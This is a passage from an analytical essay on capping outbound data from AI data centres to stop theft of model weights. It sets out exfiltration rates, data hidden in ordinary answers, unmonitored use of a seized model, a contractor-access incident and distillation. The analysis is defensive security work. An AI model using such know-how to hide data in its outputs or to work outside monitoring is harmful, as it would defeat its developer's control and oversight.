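The cap has to grow with the number of customers, while the weights stay the same size. A company that doubles its sales therefore halves the time a thief needs, unless it compresses its text further. Employees are a much smaller audience. Suppose 2,000 of them each read 50,000 words a day from an internal model. At six bytes a word, the answers come to

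2,000 × 50,000 × 6 = 600 million bytes,

which fits under a 1 GB cap without any compression. A thief who compressed the weights fourfold and obtained a tenth of that cap would need nearly seven years. Even at hundredfold compression, the theft would take 100 days.

The objection is that AI research now involves software agents that write code, run it and read the results all day, in addition to people reading answers. Rinberg estimated from about 20 colleagues' usage that a research team's AI tools send back about 5 GB a week. A hundred such teams would need about 70 GB a day, nearly as much as the compressed text of a large public service.

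Most of that data doesn't have to go far. Greenblatt proposes an intermediate data centre next to the one that holds the weights, where approved researchers and their programs would work. The link between the two could allow fairly large transfers, with a much stricter cap on what leaves the intermediate centre. The SL5 draft follows a similar plan, but bans outside network connections altogether. Researchers could still run millions of experiments inside and take out only a few graphs and tables. A thief who got the weights as far as the intermediate centre would still have to get them past the second limit.

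Some companies already have models that would suit this arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than its Mythos models and did not plan to release it. Because that model would have no customers, the company could set a much lower cap for it than for its public models.

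The restrictions still take staff time and delay other work. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Blocking outbound traffic was only one result of that effort, so a cap alone would take less work. Anthropic said most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer, which suggests that a company can make such large changes in months, but not that researchers could work comfortably under a cap of 1 GB a day.

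### Secrets small enough to fit through any link

Any useful link can carry a small secret. A ten-page description of a new training method takes up about 30 kilobytes, which a link capped at 1 GB a day can carry in less than three seconds. A thief who has to hide the description in ordinary answers, at 0.030 bits per token, needs about 8 million tokens. A provider with a terabyte of text a day sends that many in under two seconds, while the internal network with 2,000 employees would take about 40 minutes.

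Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a leak slow enough to hinder bulk theft of the weights can still reveal small secrets. The SL5 draft notes that some of these secrets would help a rival build a similar model.

A server can run a finished model without the code that trained it, so the best way to protect that code is to store it on a separate network. But the software that runs the model still reveals its architecture, and the researchers who improve the training code need both the code and a way to share their results.

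### Using or copying a model without taking its weights

A cap also does not stop someone from using the model where it is. Greenblatt expects that attackers who controlled the data centre could query the model without the usual monitoring. He thinks this is probably much less bad than theft of the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. The developer can at least cut off the attackers' access once someone notices.

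In one recent case, that took several weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems and used its models for work outside their assignments. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so even a perfect cap would have made no difference.

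Customers can also help a rival copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The link is supposed to let those answers out, so neither a cap nor a check for hidden data will block them. A billion tokens of answers would take up about 2 GB, or 0.2% of one day's text at a large provider. Brown and colleagues note that models trained this way are usually much weaker than the original. Distillation is therefore a poor substitute for stealing the weights, though it may still save a rival much of the work of developing a good model.

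Limits on each customer would do more against distillation than a cap on the total, though a rival could spread its questions over many accounts. Developers can also look for suspicious requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's explanation that when filters on its Fable model detect a distillation attempt, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told. Such filters will sometimes confuse rivals with ordinary customers who ask many questions. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use avoids the problem, since outsiders never receive the answers.
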